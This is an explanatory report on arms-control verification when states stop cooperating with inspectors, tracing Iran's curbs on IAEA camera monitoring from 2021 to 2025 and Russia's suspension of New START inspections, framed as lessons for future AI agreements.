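# When states stop cooperating with inspectors: Iran's IAEA cameras, New START inspections, and planning for AI agreements

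## Verification by consent and continuity of knowledge

Verification in arms control means checking whether states keep to the limits they have agreed. Much of it happens on the territory of the state being inspected, the host state. Inspectors need visas, a route to the site and someone to let them in. The cameras they leave behind need power, maintenance and a way to get the recordings out. The host state controls all of this and can stop it at any time without leaving the agreement.

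Iran and Russia have both withdrawn cooperation from inspectors in recent years. In 2021 Iran began to limit, and later ended, the monitoring that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the nuclear inspectorate in Vienna, had carried out under a 2015 deal on Iran's nuclear programme. Russia refused American inspections in 2022 under New START, the 2010 treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear forces, and suspended its participation in 2023. A host state withdraws cooperation when it refuses some or all of the agreed monitoring, even if it stays in the agreement. An agreement to limit the development of artificial intelligence would probably face the same problem, because it might need inspectors or instruments in data centres, and every data centre is on some state's territory.

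### Monitoring with and without permission

States also monitor one another with their own satellites and other remote sensors, which treaties call national technical means. These need no permission from the state they observe. According to the US Congressional Research Service briefing *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, the United States and Russia collect most of their verification information this way. Since the 1980s, their treaties have also required data exchanges, notifications and on-site inspections to confirm the satellite evidence.

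Satellites can photograph a missile silo or a new building, but finding out how many warheads sit under a missile's nose cone, or what a machine shop is making, requires inspectors or monitoring equipment on site.

Observation from space also works better with cooperation, because a state can hide things under roofs and covers. Article X of New START, the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* (2010), barred each party from interfering with the other's national technical means, which include satellites, and from using concealment that would impede them. The concealment ban did not apply to cover practices at missile bases or to shelters against the weather. A state that stops observing these duties can make satellites less useful, but it cannot expel them as it can inspectors.

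### How cameras and seals keep the record unbroken

Inspectors need a way to account for the time between visits, so they try to preserve continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record showing that an item or activity has not changed unobserved since someone last verified it. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) has no entry for the phrase but uses it to define containment and surveillance. Containment means the walls, containers and other structures that prevent undetected access to an item. Surveillance means observation by inspectors or recording devices.

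An inspector measures the material in a container, closes the container, passes a wire or optical fibre through the closure and joins the ends with a seal. Some seals are simple objects with a unique number and markings. Others hold a battery-powered circuit that monitors the loop and logs every opening. At the next visit the inspector examines the container, the loop and the seal, because someone could cut through the back of the container and leave the seal intact. If all three are sound, the inspector doesn't need to repeat the earlier measurement. Cameras serve a similar purpose for rooms and for items that have to move. Where material is difficult to measure again, the IAEA normally uses two such methods together.

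All this saves inspectors' time, but they still depend on the host state. The IAEA can send data from its instruments to Vienna only where the state agrees. The equipment also needs maintenance, every three months in Iran's case, according to the IAEA's *Iran Turns off Twenty-Seven Cameras* (2022). And a host state can let a camera run but withhold the recordings. The inspectors may recover them later, but until then they know no more than if the camera were off.

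### Stocks and flows

A monitoring gap is a period for which the record is missing. How much damage it does depends largely on whether the inspectors were tracking a stock or a flow.

If the main seal breaks on a store of 100 sealed containers of uranium, that alone does not prove that any material was taken, since seals also break by accident and in emergencies. Inspectors then count the containers and measure the contents. If they find 100 with the right material inside, nothing is missing. If they find 97, they know the size of the loss but not where the material went. They have to measure as well as count because an operator could replace the missing items with dummies or borrow material from another site during the inspection. The IAEA lists both as known methods of concealment. Allowing for that risk, the IAEA's general rule holds that verifying the material itself finally settles an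 anomaly in the seals or cameras.

If a workshop that makes parts for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, goes unmonitored for three months, returning inspectors cannot tell from its machine tools and remaining stock how many parts it made and shipped. If the tools can make ten parts a week, the workshop could have made up to 130 in those thirteen weeks. If the operator declares 60 and shows all 60, the inspectors can count those, but they cannot rule out another 70 in a building they have never visited. Each further unmonitored week adds ten to the possible total. Purchase records for the raw material might narrow the range, but they come mostly from the party under inspection.

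The usual remedy after a gap is re-baselining, which means measuring and declaring everything again to give later monitoring a new starting point. This restores nearly all the lost knowledge about the store, but at the workshop it only provides a baseline for future monitoring and leaves the 70 possible parts unexplained.

In June 2021, an incident at a workshop in Karaj, Iran, damaged IAEA equipment and destroyed data. The IAEA later concluded that it could not recover full continuity of knowledge about Iran's production of centrifuge rotor tubes and bellows since February 2021. If Iran resumed its commitments, the IAEA could at most check whether Iran's declarations were consistent with the information the agency had.

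A long gap in inspections can also turn a stock into a flow. The Nautilus Institute's *The DPRK Enrichment Program* recounts that in December 2002 North Korea removed the seals from a pond holding some 8,000 spent fuel rods. North Korea also expelled the last two IAEA inspectors and announced that it would reopen its reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from spent fuel. Returning inspectors could have counted the rods if they were still in the pond, but after reprocessing the inspectors would have had to reconstruct how much plutonium came out and where it went.

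### How quickly a gap matters

Whether three months without cameras is tolerable may depend on the nuclear material involved. The IAEA's planning starts from the significant quantity, the approximate amount of material from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive device. The IAEA then estimates the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn that material into finished metal components for a weapon. It assumes that the state already has the necessary plants, has tested the process and has prepared the non-nuclear parts. The estimate excludes the time needed to transport the material and assemble the device.

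The IAEA's traditional timeliness goals, which set how soon it should detect an abrupt diversion, follow roughly the same order. They apply unless the state has an Additional Protocol (a further agreement on access, described below) in force and the IAEA has concluded that the state has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
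|---|---|---|---|
| Highly enriched uranium, unirradiated | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal; 1–3 weeks from oxide or other compounds | 1 month |
| Plutonium in irradiated fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Highly enriched uranium is uranium with 20 per cent or more of the isotope uranium-235, and the goal for it amounts to a check about once a month. By the IAEA's own figures, a state that took metal the day after a visit could have weapon components two or three weeks before the inspectors came back. The other parties need a response window, the time between detecting a violation and its becoming decisive, and every day of delay in detection shortens it. If conversion takes three weeks, a camera that raises the alarm on the first day gives them nearly three weeks plus the assembly time, while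 relying on the monthly visit alone may leave them only the assembly time.

For low-enriched uranium, the same missed visit matters much less, because the state still has months of work ahead of it. Unwatched centrifuge production takes even longer to become a threat, since the state has to assemble the parts, install the machines and feed them with uranium. But the uncertainty it creates lasts, because machines built during a gap can go into use years after the cameras return.

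### Iran's three layers of monitoring

The oldest layer is the comprehensive safeguards agreement, which every state that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must conclude with the IAEA. It covers all nuclear material in the state's peaceful activities. The state declares what it has, and inspectors compare the declarations with the plant's records and their own measurements. The full procedures apply only once uranium is pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched, so they don't cover mining and ore processing. They also don't give the IAEA a running count of new centrifuges, because an empty centrifuge contains no nuclear material.

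Under an Additional Protocol, a state also reports on its uranium mines and concentration plants and gives the IAEA access to more places, where the agency can take swabs and other samples and analyse them for traces of nuclear work. The IAEA adopted the model text in 1997, after inspectors had found undeclared material and activities at undeclared sites in states that already had comprehensive agreements. The IAEA can draw what it calls the broader conclusion, that all nuclear material in a state remains in peaceful activities, only if the state has both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol in force. Iran agreed to apply a protocol provisionally under the 2015 deal, without having ratified it.

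That deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), added the third layer. Iran accepted limits on enrichment and other activities in return for relief from sanctions. An IAEA report to its Board of Governors (2024) lists the monitoring tasks that came with the limits, including daily access on request to the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and checks on the mechanical testing of centrifuges. Instruments measured enrichment in real time and the output of the heavy water plant, and cameras recorded activity in the workshops that made centrifuge parts. According to World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras*, the 27 cameras that Iran ordered out in June 2022 were part of this layer, while about 40 others came under the safeguards agreement. The JCPOA equipment was the easiest for Iran to reject because it had been added on top of older obligations. It also monitored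 the flows, which are the part of the programme that later inspections are least able to reconstruct.

### New START's four tools

New START limited each side to 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, 1,550 warheads counted as deployed on them, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2016), monitoring was cheaper and less complex than under the 1991 START treaty. It relied on four main tools besides national technical means.

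New START allowed each side eighteen on-site inspections a year, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), a note published for the American Society of International Law. At missile, submarine and air bases, inspectors checked the declared numbers of weapons, including the warheads on deployed missiles. Other inspections covered weapons in storage, conversions and eliminations, and sites that a party said it no longer used. The warhead count depended heavily on inspections because the treaty counted the warheads actually mounted on each missile instead of assuming a standard load. Eighteen inspections a year across a country's forces are far fewer than monthly checks at every site, but this was probably acceptable because the arsenals were so large that a handful of uncounted warheads would have changed little.

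In data exchanges twice a year, each side updated a shared database of its weapons and their locations. Every missile and heavy bomber had a unique identifier, so inspectors could match the one they were examining to its entry in the database.

Notifications kept the database current between updates. A party sent one through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, the two governments' dedicated channel, when a weapon moved or changed status or when it planned a missile launch. By February 2023, the two sides had exchanged 25,449 notifications and conducted 328 inspections. When notifications stop, the last database becomes outdated, as an old parts count does when a workshop goes unmonitored, but a full new declaration and a round of inspections could restore much of the lost information.

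Telemetry is the measurements a missile transmits during a test flight. The parties exchanged it on equal terms, in amounts they had to agree on. It helps the other side understand what a missile can do, but shows little about how many the owner has deployed.

### Pause, curb, suspension and withdrawal

Monitoring can stop in ways that differ greatly in law and politics, even if they look the same at a missile base. In an agreed pause, both sides stop for a shared reason, as the United States and Russia did with inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Each side's knowledge of the other still becomes outdated, but neither has refused to cooperate.

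In a partial curb, one state stops some of the monitoring but keeps to other obligations. Iran did this in February 2021, when it ended the extra JCPOA measures but left its safeguards agreement in force. Russia did it in August 2022, when it declared all its facilities temporarily exempt from inspection but said it remained committed to the treaty. The state often cites a clause that permits the curb, and the other party then has to argue about the clause as well as the missing inspections.

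A state can go further and declare its participation in an agreement suspended without withdrawing, as Russia did with New START in February 2023. Article XIV, which governs the treaty's duration and end, provides for withdrawal but not suspension. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and held that Russia was still bound by its obligations.

A state that formally withdraws follows the exit procedure in the treaty. New START allowed a party to leave if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. The party had to state what those events were, and the treaty would end three months after the other side received the notice. The United States withdrew from two earlier arms control treaties with Russia, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019. Formal withdrawal gives the other party a date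 to plan for and releases it from its own limits. If a state instead curbs or suspends its cooperation, the other party has to decide how long to keep observing the limits when it can no longer fully check whether that state is doing the same.

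## Iran, February 2021 to May 2022: cameras kept running, footage withheld

Iran's curb on monitoring began with a law. On 27 November 2020, assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a prominent Iranian nuclear scientist. Two days later, parliament voted 232 to 14 for a bill to revive nuclear work that the JCPOA had limited, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. The Guardian Council, which reviews Iranian legislation, approved the bill on 2 December.

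The law gave the government little discretion. In the English text published by the National Iranian American Council (NIAC), *Iranian Parliament Bill on Nuclear Program*, Article 1 required the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran (AEOI), the state nuclear body, to produce at least 120 kg of uranium enriched to 20 per cent every year. Article 6 required the government to stop all inspections beyond the safeguards agreement, including those under the Additional Protocol, if the other parties to the JCPOA did not restore Iran's banking relations and remove the barriers to its oil exports within two months. Under Article 9, officials who refused to carry out the law faced criminal penalties.

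Iran presented the law as a response to the American withdrawal from the deal in 2018 and the sanctions that followed. In an explanatory note, which the IAEA circulated as *Communication dated 29 January 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021), Iran said its steps were reversible if the other parties met their commitments and lifted the sanctions. Iran could restore access in a day, but nobody could recover what a camera would have recorded while it was off. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, warned Iran on 11 February 2021 that without the extra monitoring the agency might be unable to recover the knowledge it would need to resume its work later.

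On 15 February Iran listed the measures it would stop on 23 February. The IAEA told its Board that the list covered the Additional Protocol, access under the JCPOA, and the monitoring of uranium ore concentrate, enrichment and centrifuge parts. It also included modified Code 3.1, which obliges a state to tell the IAEA about a new nuclear facility as soon as it decides to build one. Grossi replied that this rule was part of Iran's safeguards arrangements and that Iran could not suspend it on its own. Iran stopped applying it anyway, and later told the agency it had no plans for a new facility in the near future.

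### What inspectors could still see

Under the safeguards agreement, which stayed in force, inspectors kept regular access to the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, though no longer daily access on request. They still counted the cascades, the linked chains of centrifuges that enrich uranium, and in April 2021 they verified that Iran had begun enriching to 60 per cent. They could measure enriched uranium once the operator had removed it from the process. For material still inside the machines and pipes, they relied on Iran's estimates until the annual inventory check, so the agency's figure for the whole stockpile, 2,441.3 kg at the end of August 2021, was an estimate.

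The agency lost far more of its view of centrifuge manufacture and other work that did not involve enriched uranium. *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 23 February 2021) was its last report from the period of full monitoring. In it, the agency could report that Iran had taken 97 centrifuges out of storage to replace failed machines, had tested three centrifuges of one advanced type for 90 days, and held 131.4 tonnes of heavy water, which some reactors use. By 7 September, the agency had no information on Iran's stock of rotor tubes, the spinning cylinders at the heart of a centrifuge, or of bellows, the flexible joints between their segments. It relied on commercial satellite images to judge that the heavy water plant was still producing.

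### The temporary technical understanding

Grossi flew to Tehran and on 21 February, two days before the cut-off, issued a joint statement with Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of the AEOI. They announced that Iran would continue to apply its safeguards agreement in full. The IAEA and Iran had also reached a "temporary bilateral technical understanding", compatible with the new law, under which the IAEA would continue its necessary monitoring for up to three months. A technical annex contained the details.

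The understanding covered the cameras added under the JCPOA, the instrument that measured enrichment at Natanz and the flow meter at the heavy water plant. They all kept recording to their own storage media, but inspectors could not view the recordings. About every three months, inspectors were to visit, service the equipment and replace the media. The used media stayed in Iran under seal. The agency would receive the recordings if and when Iran resumed its JCPOA commitments.

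The three-month interval came from the IAEA's standard practice for equipment that does not regularly transmit data to its headquarters. If left longer, such equipment may fail or run out of storage without anyone in Vienna knowing. The understanding therefore depended on Iran's active help several times a year, even though inspectors saw none of the footage.

Keeping the cameras running preserved the chance to reconstruct events later. If Iran had returned to the deal in early 2022, it would have had to declare how many rotor tubes and bellows it had made since February 2021, and inspectors could have compared the declaration with about a year of footage from the workshops. A declaration of 500 tubes would have looked doubtful if the footage had shown machines making far more.

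The arrangement gave the IAEA no current information from its cameras. In January 2022 Iran told the agency that it would make rotor tubes and bellows at a new workshop in Esfahan, and inspectors installed cameras there within days. That spring, Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, pointed out that the IAEA could not confirm production had begun because it had no access to the recordings. Grossi had acknowledged the loss of access from the start, telling reporters, "There is less access, let's face it," according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA secures 'temporary understanding' with Iran*.

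### Extensions and lapses

The first three months ended on 24 May 2021. That day Grossi and Salehi agreed that the equipment would keep running, and Iran would keep the recordings, until 24 June. Four days later Iran wrote to the agency that the understanding had expired, that Iran had decided not to extend it, and that it had also decided not to erase the recordings for up to a month. On Grossi's account the extension was a mutual agreement that neither side could end alone, but Iran treated keeping or erasing the recordings as its own choice.

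As 24 June approached, Grossi wrote to ask what would happen next. Iran did not reply, and he wrote again on 29 June. The agency received only informal indications that its equipment was still running and that the recordings were safe. It could not check this because its inspectors had been unable to reach the equipment since 25 May. The three-month servicing limit would run out around 24 August. The agency asked for access between 21 and 29 August but did not get it.

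Bloomberg's *Nuclear Monitors Say Surveillance Gear Missing in Iran* (2021) reported that Iran's change of government that summer had held up talks on restoring the JCPOA. On 7 September Grossi told the Board that Iran had failed to engage on the matter for several months. He also reported that the agency's confidence that it could maintain continuity of knowledge had already been declining and had fallen significantly further since the servicing limit passed.

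Five days later, on the eve of a Board meeting, Grossi returned to Tehran, where he and Mohammad Eslami, Salehi's successor, issued a second joint statement. It allowed inspectors to service "the identified equipment" and replace the storage media, which would stay in Iran under the seals of both organisations. According to Daily Sabah's *Iran does not abide by agreement on monitoring equipment*, the deal came just as the memory cards were due to fill up, and it persuaded Western governments not to seek a resolution criticising Iran at that meeting. The E3 (2021), the negotiating group of France, Germany and the United Kingdom, welcomed the deal and urged Iran to carry it out without delay. Grossi called it a stopgap to allow time for diplomacy, as quoted in The Iran Primer's *Iran, Nuclear Watchdog Reach Deal on Monitoring*.

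Inspectors serviced the equipment at every location except one between 20 and 22 September, almost four weeks past the limit. In a June 2022 summary, the IAEA wrote that Iran had continued to permit servicing "at the necessary three-month intervals", which ignores the delay in summer 2021. The agency could determine whether the cameras had recorded without a break through those extra weeks only by examining recordings it was not allowed to see.

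### The attack on the Karaj workshop

The exception was a workshop at Karaj, north-west of Tehran, which made rotor tubes and bellows. An explosion damaged it on 23 June 2021, a day before the one-month extension ran out. Iran at first suggested it had foiled a sabotage plot, but satellite images later showed parts of the roof missing, as Bloomberg reported. The Times of Israel's *IAEA says its equipment in Iran was damaged in blast* described a reported drone attack with ties to Israel, and Iran blamed Israel.

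The IAEA had four cameras in the workshop. Iran told the agency that it had removed them after the explosion. Iran did not answer a letter of 9 July asking to examine them. After a second request in August, it offered to show them at an AEOI site, where inspectors saw them on 4 September. The explosion had destroyed one camera and severely damaged another, and the other two appeared intact. Inspectors recovered the storage media from three of the cameras and put them under seal without examining them, so they didn't know whether the data were readable. The remains of the destroyed camera included neither its storage medium nor its recording unit.

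The missing storage medium may have held little footage. The August servicing deadline implies that inspectors had last changed the media in late May, so it would have held about a month of recordings from one of four cameras. But nobody outside Iran could establish how it had disappeared. Grossi said in December that he doubted the footage was really missing, according to Business Recorder. Tasnim News Agency's *Official Rejects IAEA’s Account of Camera Memory at Iran’s Nuclear Site* reported an unnamed AEOI official's reply that the sabotage had destroyed the storage device and that the IAEA should answer for failing to prevent such attacks. A wrecked camera with missing parts is consistent with either account. Iran had removed the cameras from the workshop more than two months before inspectors saw them, so the inspectors could not examine the scene.

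### Six months without cameras

The larger gap in the monitoring record at Karaj came after the explosion. In August the IAEA told Iran that new cameras had to be running before the workshop began making parts again. An idle workshop makes no parts to track, so if the cameras went in first, the damage to the record would be limited to whatever had happened up to 23 June. If production started first, parts could leave the building unrecorded, and releasing sealed footage later would not help because none would exist.

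The IAEA understood the September joint statement to cover Karaj. Its inspectors arrived at the complex on 26 September to install cameras or, if the workshop was still under repair, to confirm that production had not resumed. The IAEA reported the same day that Iran had not let them into the workshop. According to EA WorldView (2021), Iran's envoy, Kazem Gharibabadi, replied that the statement did not cover Karaj, because the complex was still under security and judicial investigation. He added that Iran's decisions on the monitoring equipment were political rather than legal and did not entitle the agency to anything.

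The published wording gave Iran some support. The statement allowed inspectors to service equipment and replace storage media, but it did not mention replacing cameras that Iran had removed. It also referred to "identified" equipment without listing it. Grossi answered that the agreement excluded no location, and that he had made clear in all his discussions with Eslami that it included every step needed to maintain continuity of knowledge. Euronews (2021) also described Karaj as one of the sites where Iran had agreed to grant access. The dispute might have been harder to start if the statement had named the Karaj workshop, which was already the agency's most urgent problem when the two men met.

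Iran refused access twice more in October. It then told the agency that its security and judicial authorities were investigating whether "terrorists" had used the IAEA's cameras to launch the attack, and asked the agency to waive the cameras' legal immunity. The IAEA reported in November that Grossi categorically rejected the idea that the cameras had played a role in the attack. He argued that they were commercially available models, which the agency checked on delivery and kept under continuous control afterward. He offered to let Iranian officials inspect them with IAEA inspectors present.

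By then the workshop was reportedly producing again, which Arms Control Association's *Iran Continues Blocking IAEA Access* cited as a reason for growing concern. The United States warned that if inspectors did not get access to Karaj, the Board would have to hold a special meeting before the end of the year to vote on censuring Iran, according to The Iran Primer's *Iran and IAEA Reach Compromise on Karaj*. Grossi travelled to Tehran on 23 November and came back without a result. The next day he warned that the agency was close to being unable to maintain continuity of knowledge, as Arms Control Association's *Iran, IAEA Resolve Access Dispute* recounts.

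On 15 December, Grossi and Eslami agreed that the IAEA would give Iranian security and judicial officials a sample camera to analyse with its inspectors present, and would reinstall cameras at Karaj before the end of the month. The IAEA did both, and also replaced the storage media in all the other JCPOA cameras.

The workshop had gone about six months without cameras. Iran had stopped declaring its output of rotor tubes and bellows in February 2021, so inspectors had no current declaration to compare with a count. The IAEA could learn little from tracking raw material either, because even before February Iran had been making rotor tubes from carbon fibre that was not under continuous IAEA seals or surveillance. In June 2022 the agency had no proof of production at the workshop before the new cameras went in, but it was "not certain that no production had taken place there."

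Iran and the agency handled the next moves better. In January 2022, when Iran announced that it would make the parts at Esfahan instead, inspectors sealed all the production machines at Karaj before removing the cameras. By early April Iran had moved the machines to Natanz, where inspectors found the seals still in place. Iran asked for cameras on 9 April. Inspectors had installed them by 12 April and then removed the seals, and Iran told the agency that the machines would start the following day, according to the IAEA. Throughout, either a seal or a camera would have recorded any use of the machines. The same procedure at Karaj in the summer of 2021 would have prevented most of the agency's uncertainty, though the footage from Natanz also went into storage unseen.

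### What the bargain was worth

The best argument for the understanding is that the alternative was worse. By February 2021 the law was in force and Iran had set the date for ending the extra monitoring. Without the understanding, that monitoring would have stopped entirely, and the IAEA would have known no more about centrifuge production than it did with sealed footage. The recordings at least preserved a way to account for that production later if the nuclear deal was restored. Iran and the new Biden administration were both signalling interest in returning to compliance but had not agreed on the steps or their order, as Davenport (2021) wrote for the Arms Control Association. If the cameras had stopped recording that month, any restored deal would have started with a period of unexplained centrifuge production, which would have grown with every week of talks.

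In November 2021 the agency judged that the understanding had helped to maintain continuity of knowledge, but that repeated extensions were becoming a significant challenge to its ability to restore that continuity. The three-month arrangement had by then run for nine months. The longer it ran, the more footage inspectors would have to reconcile with Iran's declarations, and the more chances there were for a camera to fail or a storage medium to go missing.

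But the inspectors would get the footage only if Iran returned to the JCPOA. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2021) noted that Iran had promised the data for a later, unspecified date. If Iran had been diverting rotor tubes to a secret enrichment plant and the cameras had recorded it, Iran would have had a strong reason never to meet the condition. The inspectors were therefore most likely to receive the recordings if they showed nothing alarming. The footage could help reassure the other parties after a settlement, but since the inspectors would not see it before then, it could not provide a warning or lengthen the response window.

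Holding the footage also gave Iran something to bargain with. Seals would show if someone had opened the stored media, but they could not stop Iran from destroying the media, and in its letter of May 2021 Iran had treated erasure as an option. Twice in four months, Western governments held back from a confrontation at the Board in return for access that, on the IAEA's reading, Iran had already agreed to. Two weeks after the first of these deals, Iran turned inspectors away at Karaj. On 27 September the E3 complained that Grossi had been forced to report non-cooperation so soon after the agreement, and warned that without new cameras at Karaj the agency would lose the ability to re-establish continuity of knowledge.

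Iran also used the time to enrich uranium. It had none enriched to 60 per cent in February 2021. The IAEA estimated the stock at 10 kg by the end of August and at 33.2 kg in a report of March 2022. It is hard to blame the understanding for this, since the law required more enrichment whatever happened to the cameras, and inspectors could follow the growth through the safeguards agreement. But as the talks dragged on, Iran gained material and experience, while the other parties were still waiting for recordings that they might never see.

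The understanding was probably worth having, because the IAEA gave up little that it could have kept. It worked best as a short-term measure while both sides expected a settlement soon. As the months passed, more of the agency's knowledge depended on material that Iran held in storage. By the end of May 2022, that material covered about fifteen months of centrifuge production, with the gap at Karaj in the middle.

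## Iran, June 2022 to June 2025: cameras removed and centrifuges uncounted

The arrangement for sealed footage ended in June 2022, in a dispute over older nuclear work. Since 2018 the IAEA had been investigating signs that Iran had not declared nuclear material and activities from before 2004. On 6 June Grossi told the Board that Iran had given no technically credible explanation for uranium at three undeclared sites. Two days later the Board voted 30 to 2, with three abstentions, for a resolution censuring Iran (Davenport, 2022, *IAEA Board Rebukes Iran*). France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States had sponsored it. Eslami, the head of the AEOI, said the investigation was based on fake documents supplied by Iran's enemies.

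Also on 8 June, Iran announced that it had shut off two monitoring devices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran is removing 27 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites, U.N. says*. These were the online enrichment monitor at Natanz and the flow meter at the heavy water plant. The newspaper wrongly linked the flow meter to enrichment. In a letter the same day, Iran told the agency that both devices and the 27 cameras added under the JCPOA would be removed, and asked it to arrange for inspectors to be present.

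On 9 June the inspectors themselves removed cameras from a research centre in Tehran and two centrifuge workshops at Esfahan, while state media showed workers disconnecting the power from two cameras. The inspectors finished removing the equipment on 11 June. About 40 other cameras, which the safeguards agreement required, stayed in place.

None of the removed equipment left Iran. Inspectors stored the cameras and their recordings under IAEA seals at the sites where the cameras had been in use, as the agency had agreed with the AEOI. When a reporter asked Grossi what would happen to the recordings, he replied that it was "not clear", according to the transcript in The Iran Primer's *JCPOA Faces "Fatal Blow"*. Iran had already been withholding the recordings before that week, but once the cameras were removed, no new recordings were made.

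### What inspectors lost and kept

In November 2022 the IAEA listed the monitoring it could no longer do. Some of it had stopped in February 2021, and the rest stopped when the equipment was removed.

| Activity | What the agency had lost | What it still had |
|---|---|---|
| Making rotor tubes, bellows and assembled rotors | Workshop cameras; Iran's declarations of output and stock | No regular source of information |
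| Testing and storing centrifuges | Cameras on test equipment and stored machines | Counts of the machines installed at the enrichment plants |
| Heavy water | Flow meter; production and stock figures | Commercial satellite images showing whether the plant was running |
| Uranium ore concentrate | Cameras; figures for production, purchases and deliveries | Checks on nuclear material at the conversion plant and beyond |
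| Enrichment | Continuous readings at Natanz; daily access on request | Regular access; measurement of uranium once it left the process |

The agency lost its ability to monitor centrifuges at every stage before Iran installed them. It could not tell how many rotors Iran was making, which centrifuge models they were for, or whether Iran was replacing broken centrifuges from its declared stock or with new ones. In August 2022, Iran had inspectors remove the seals from a flow-forming machine, a machine tool it had previously used to make centrifuge parts. If Iran used the machine for that purpose again, no camera would record its output.

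Inspectors could still track the enriched uranium closely. They saw Iran cut its production of uranium enriched to 60 per cent by about two-thirds in mid-2023, then raise it sharply in December 2024, to more than 34 kg a month at Fordow. By May 2025, the IAEA had verified all the 60 per cent material Iran had produced at its two plants. The agency put the total stockpile at 9,247.6 kg and relied on Iranian estimates for only a small part of that figure.

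Inspectors could also catch undeclared changes during the remaining inspections. In January 2023, they found that Iran had connected two cascades of advanced IR-6 centrifuges at Fordow in a way substantially different from what it had declared. They also found uranium particles enriched to 83.7 per cent, close to weapons grade. Iran agreed to more frequent and intensive inspections. The IAEA later accepted Iran's explanation for the particles and found no sign that Iran had been accumulating uranium enriched above 60 per cent.

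So the agency had a good view of what happened inside the declared plants. But if Iran were building a secret plant, the evidence would probably be in the centrifuge workshops, where inspectors had lost the most visibility. A secret plant would also need uranium. If Iran took it from the declared enriched stock, inspectors would notice the loss when they next measured the material. If Iran instead started with ore concentrate that nobody had counted, it would need an undeclared conversion plant and far more enrichment work to reach weapons grade.

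### Grossi's three or four weeks

On 9 June Grossi said the agency had three to four weeks before it lost the ability to reconstruct events. He told reporters that if Iran had not restored the cameras by then, it would be a "fatal blow" to reviving the JCPOA. He said the agency could make projections for a short gap because it knew Iran's facilities and production capacities, but his experts had told him that beyond a few weeks "we cannot really know."

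The reasoning holds for a short interruption. Suppose, for illustration, that Iran's workshops could make at most 400 centrifuges a month. A four-week gap would then leave fewer than 400 machines to account for, a little over two full cascades. Inspectors could compare that ceiling with Iran's declaration and with the footage from before and after the gap. In such a calculation, the uncertainty grows steadily from the first day, with no sudden change in the fourth week. The IAEA published no calculation showing why it set the limit there.

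The projections also had a weak basis. The agency had not seen any workshop footage since February 2021, so it could know the machines' capacity but not their recent output. Iran had also moved production between sites twice in the first four months of 2022, and a ceiling based on known workshops would be too low if Iran opened another one.

Grossi's written report to the Board was more cautious than his remarks to the press. The damage at Karaj had already ruled out a complete record of rotor and bellows production. If the cameras returned quickly, the agency could still check whether Iran's declarations were consistent with the footage, provided the stored recordings remained under seal. After a longer interruption, the same check would require "significantly more stringent safeguards measures". The deadline is therefore best understood as a rough estimate of when projections would stop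 being good enough and the agency would have to rely on Iranian records.

### What a new baseline would need

The cameras did not return within four weeks. In September 2022, after more than twelve weeks without them, the IAEA still described how it could recover much of its knowledge if Iran resumed its JCPOA commitments. In November, it described the necessary work in more detail.

The agency would first have to confirm that the recordings made between February 2021 and June 2022 were complete and accurate, and compare them with Iran's declarations. The Institute for Science and International Security (2022) called sifting this footage an enormous task. No footage existed for the months after the cameras were removed, so Iran would have to hand over all its related records for that period. Inspectors would check those records for consistency, partly through the wider access allowed by the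 Additional Protocol.

Even if Iran did everything asked of it, the IAEA expected "considerable challenges" in confirming the declared inventories of centrifuges, heavy water and ore concentrate. The agency was confident that it could eventually establish a new baseline for future monitoring, but this would take considerable time and leave some uncertainty, which would grow the longer the gap lasted. It would also not be able to rule out that Iran had worked at a significantly different rate after June 2022 than before.

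### The joint statement of March 2023

Grossi returned to Tehran in March 2023, met President Ebrahim Raisi and agreed on another joint statement with Eslami. Iran would voluntarily allow "further appropriate verification and monitoring activities", and a technical meeting would settle the details. Grossi likened the measures to a tourniquet, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran, IAEA in monitoring breakthrough*.

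Back in Vienna, Grossi said that Iran had agreed to reinstall cameras and other devices to monitor the production of centrifuge parts, heavy water and ore concentrate. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comments on the Recent IAEA NPT Safeguards Report* pointed out that the statement itself did not include these commitments. The September 2021 statement had left similar room for dispute over Karaj.

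In early May inspectors installed cameras at workshops in Esfahan that made rotor tubes and bellows. They also fitted enrichment monitors at Fordow and the pilot plant in Natanz, to detect changes in enrichment more quickly. Grossi told the Board in June that there had been some progress, but less than he had hoped (IAEA, 2023).

The problems of 2021 soon recurred, as the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023) describes. On 7 June Iran stated that neither the old recordings nor the new ones fell under the joint statement, because parliament's law had ended all transparency measures under the JCPOA. In July the agency asked to service the Esfahan cameras in mid-August, at about the three-month limit. Iran did not reply. Inspectors reached the cameras on 2 September, four months after installing them, and left the recordings on site under Iranian and agency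 seals.

Iran also refused to let the agency install cameras at another location where it made the same parts. Inspectors therefore could not have worked out total production from the Esfahan footage alone, even if Iran had released it, and Iran could have shifted work to the location without cameras. By May 2025 the agency still had no access to the recordings, according to Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable*, an assessment by the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, an American research group.

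The new enrichment monitors were more promising, since the first data showed that they worked. But before the agency could use them regularly, it needed technical adjustments and changes to the plants' operating procedures, which it was still discussing with Iran in September. The monitors also covered only enrichment, which inspectors could already measure when they visited the plants. The agency most needed to monitor centrifuge manufacturing, where the joint statement had achieved the least.

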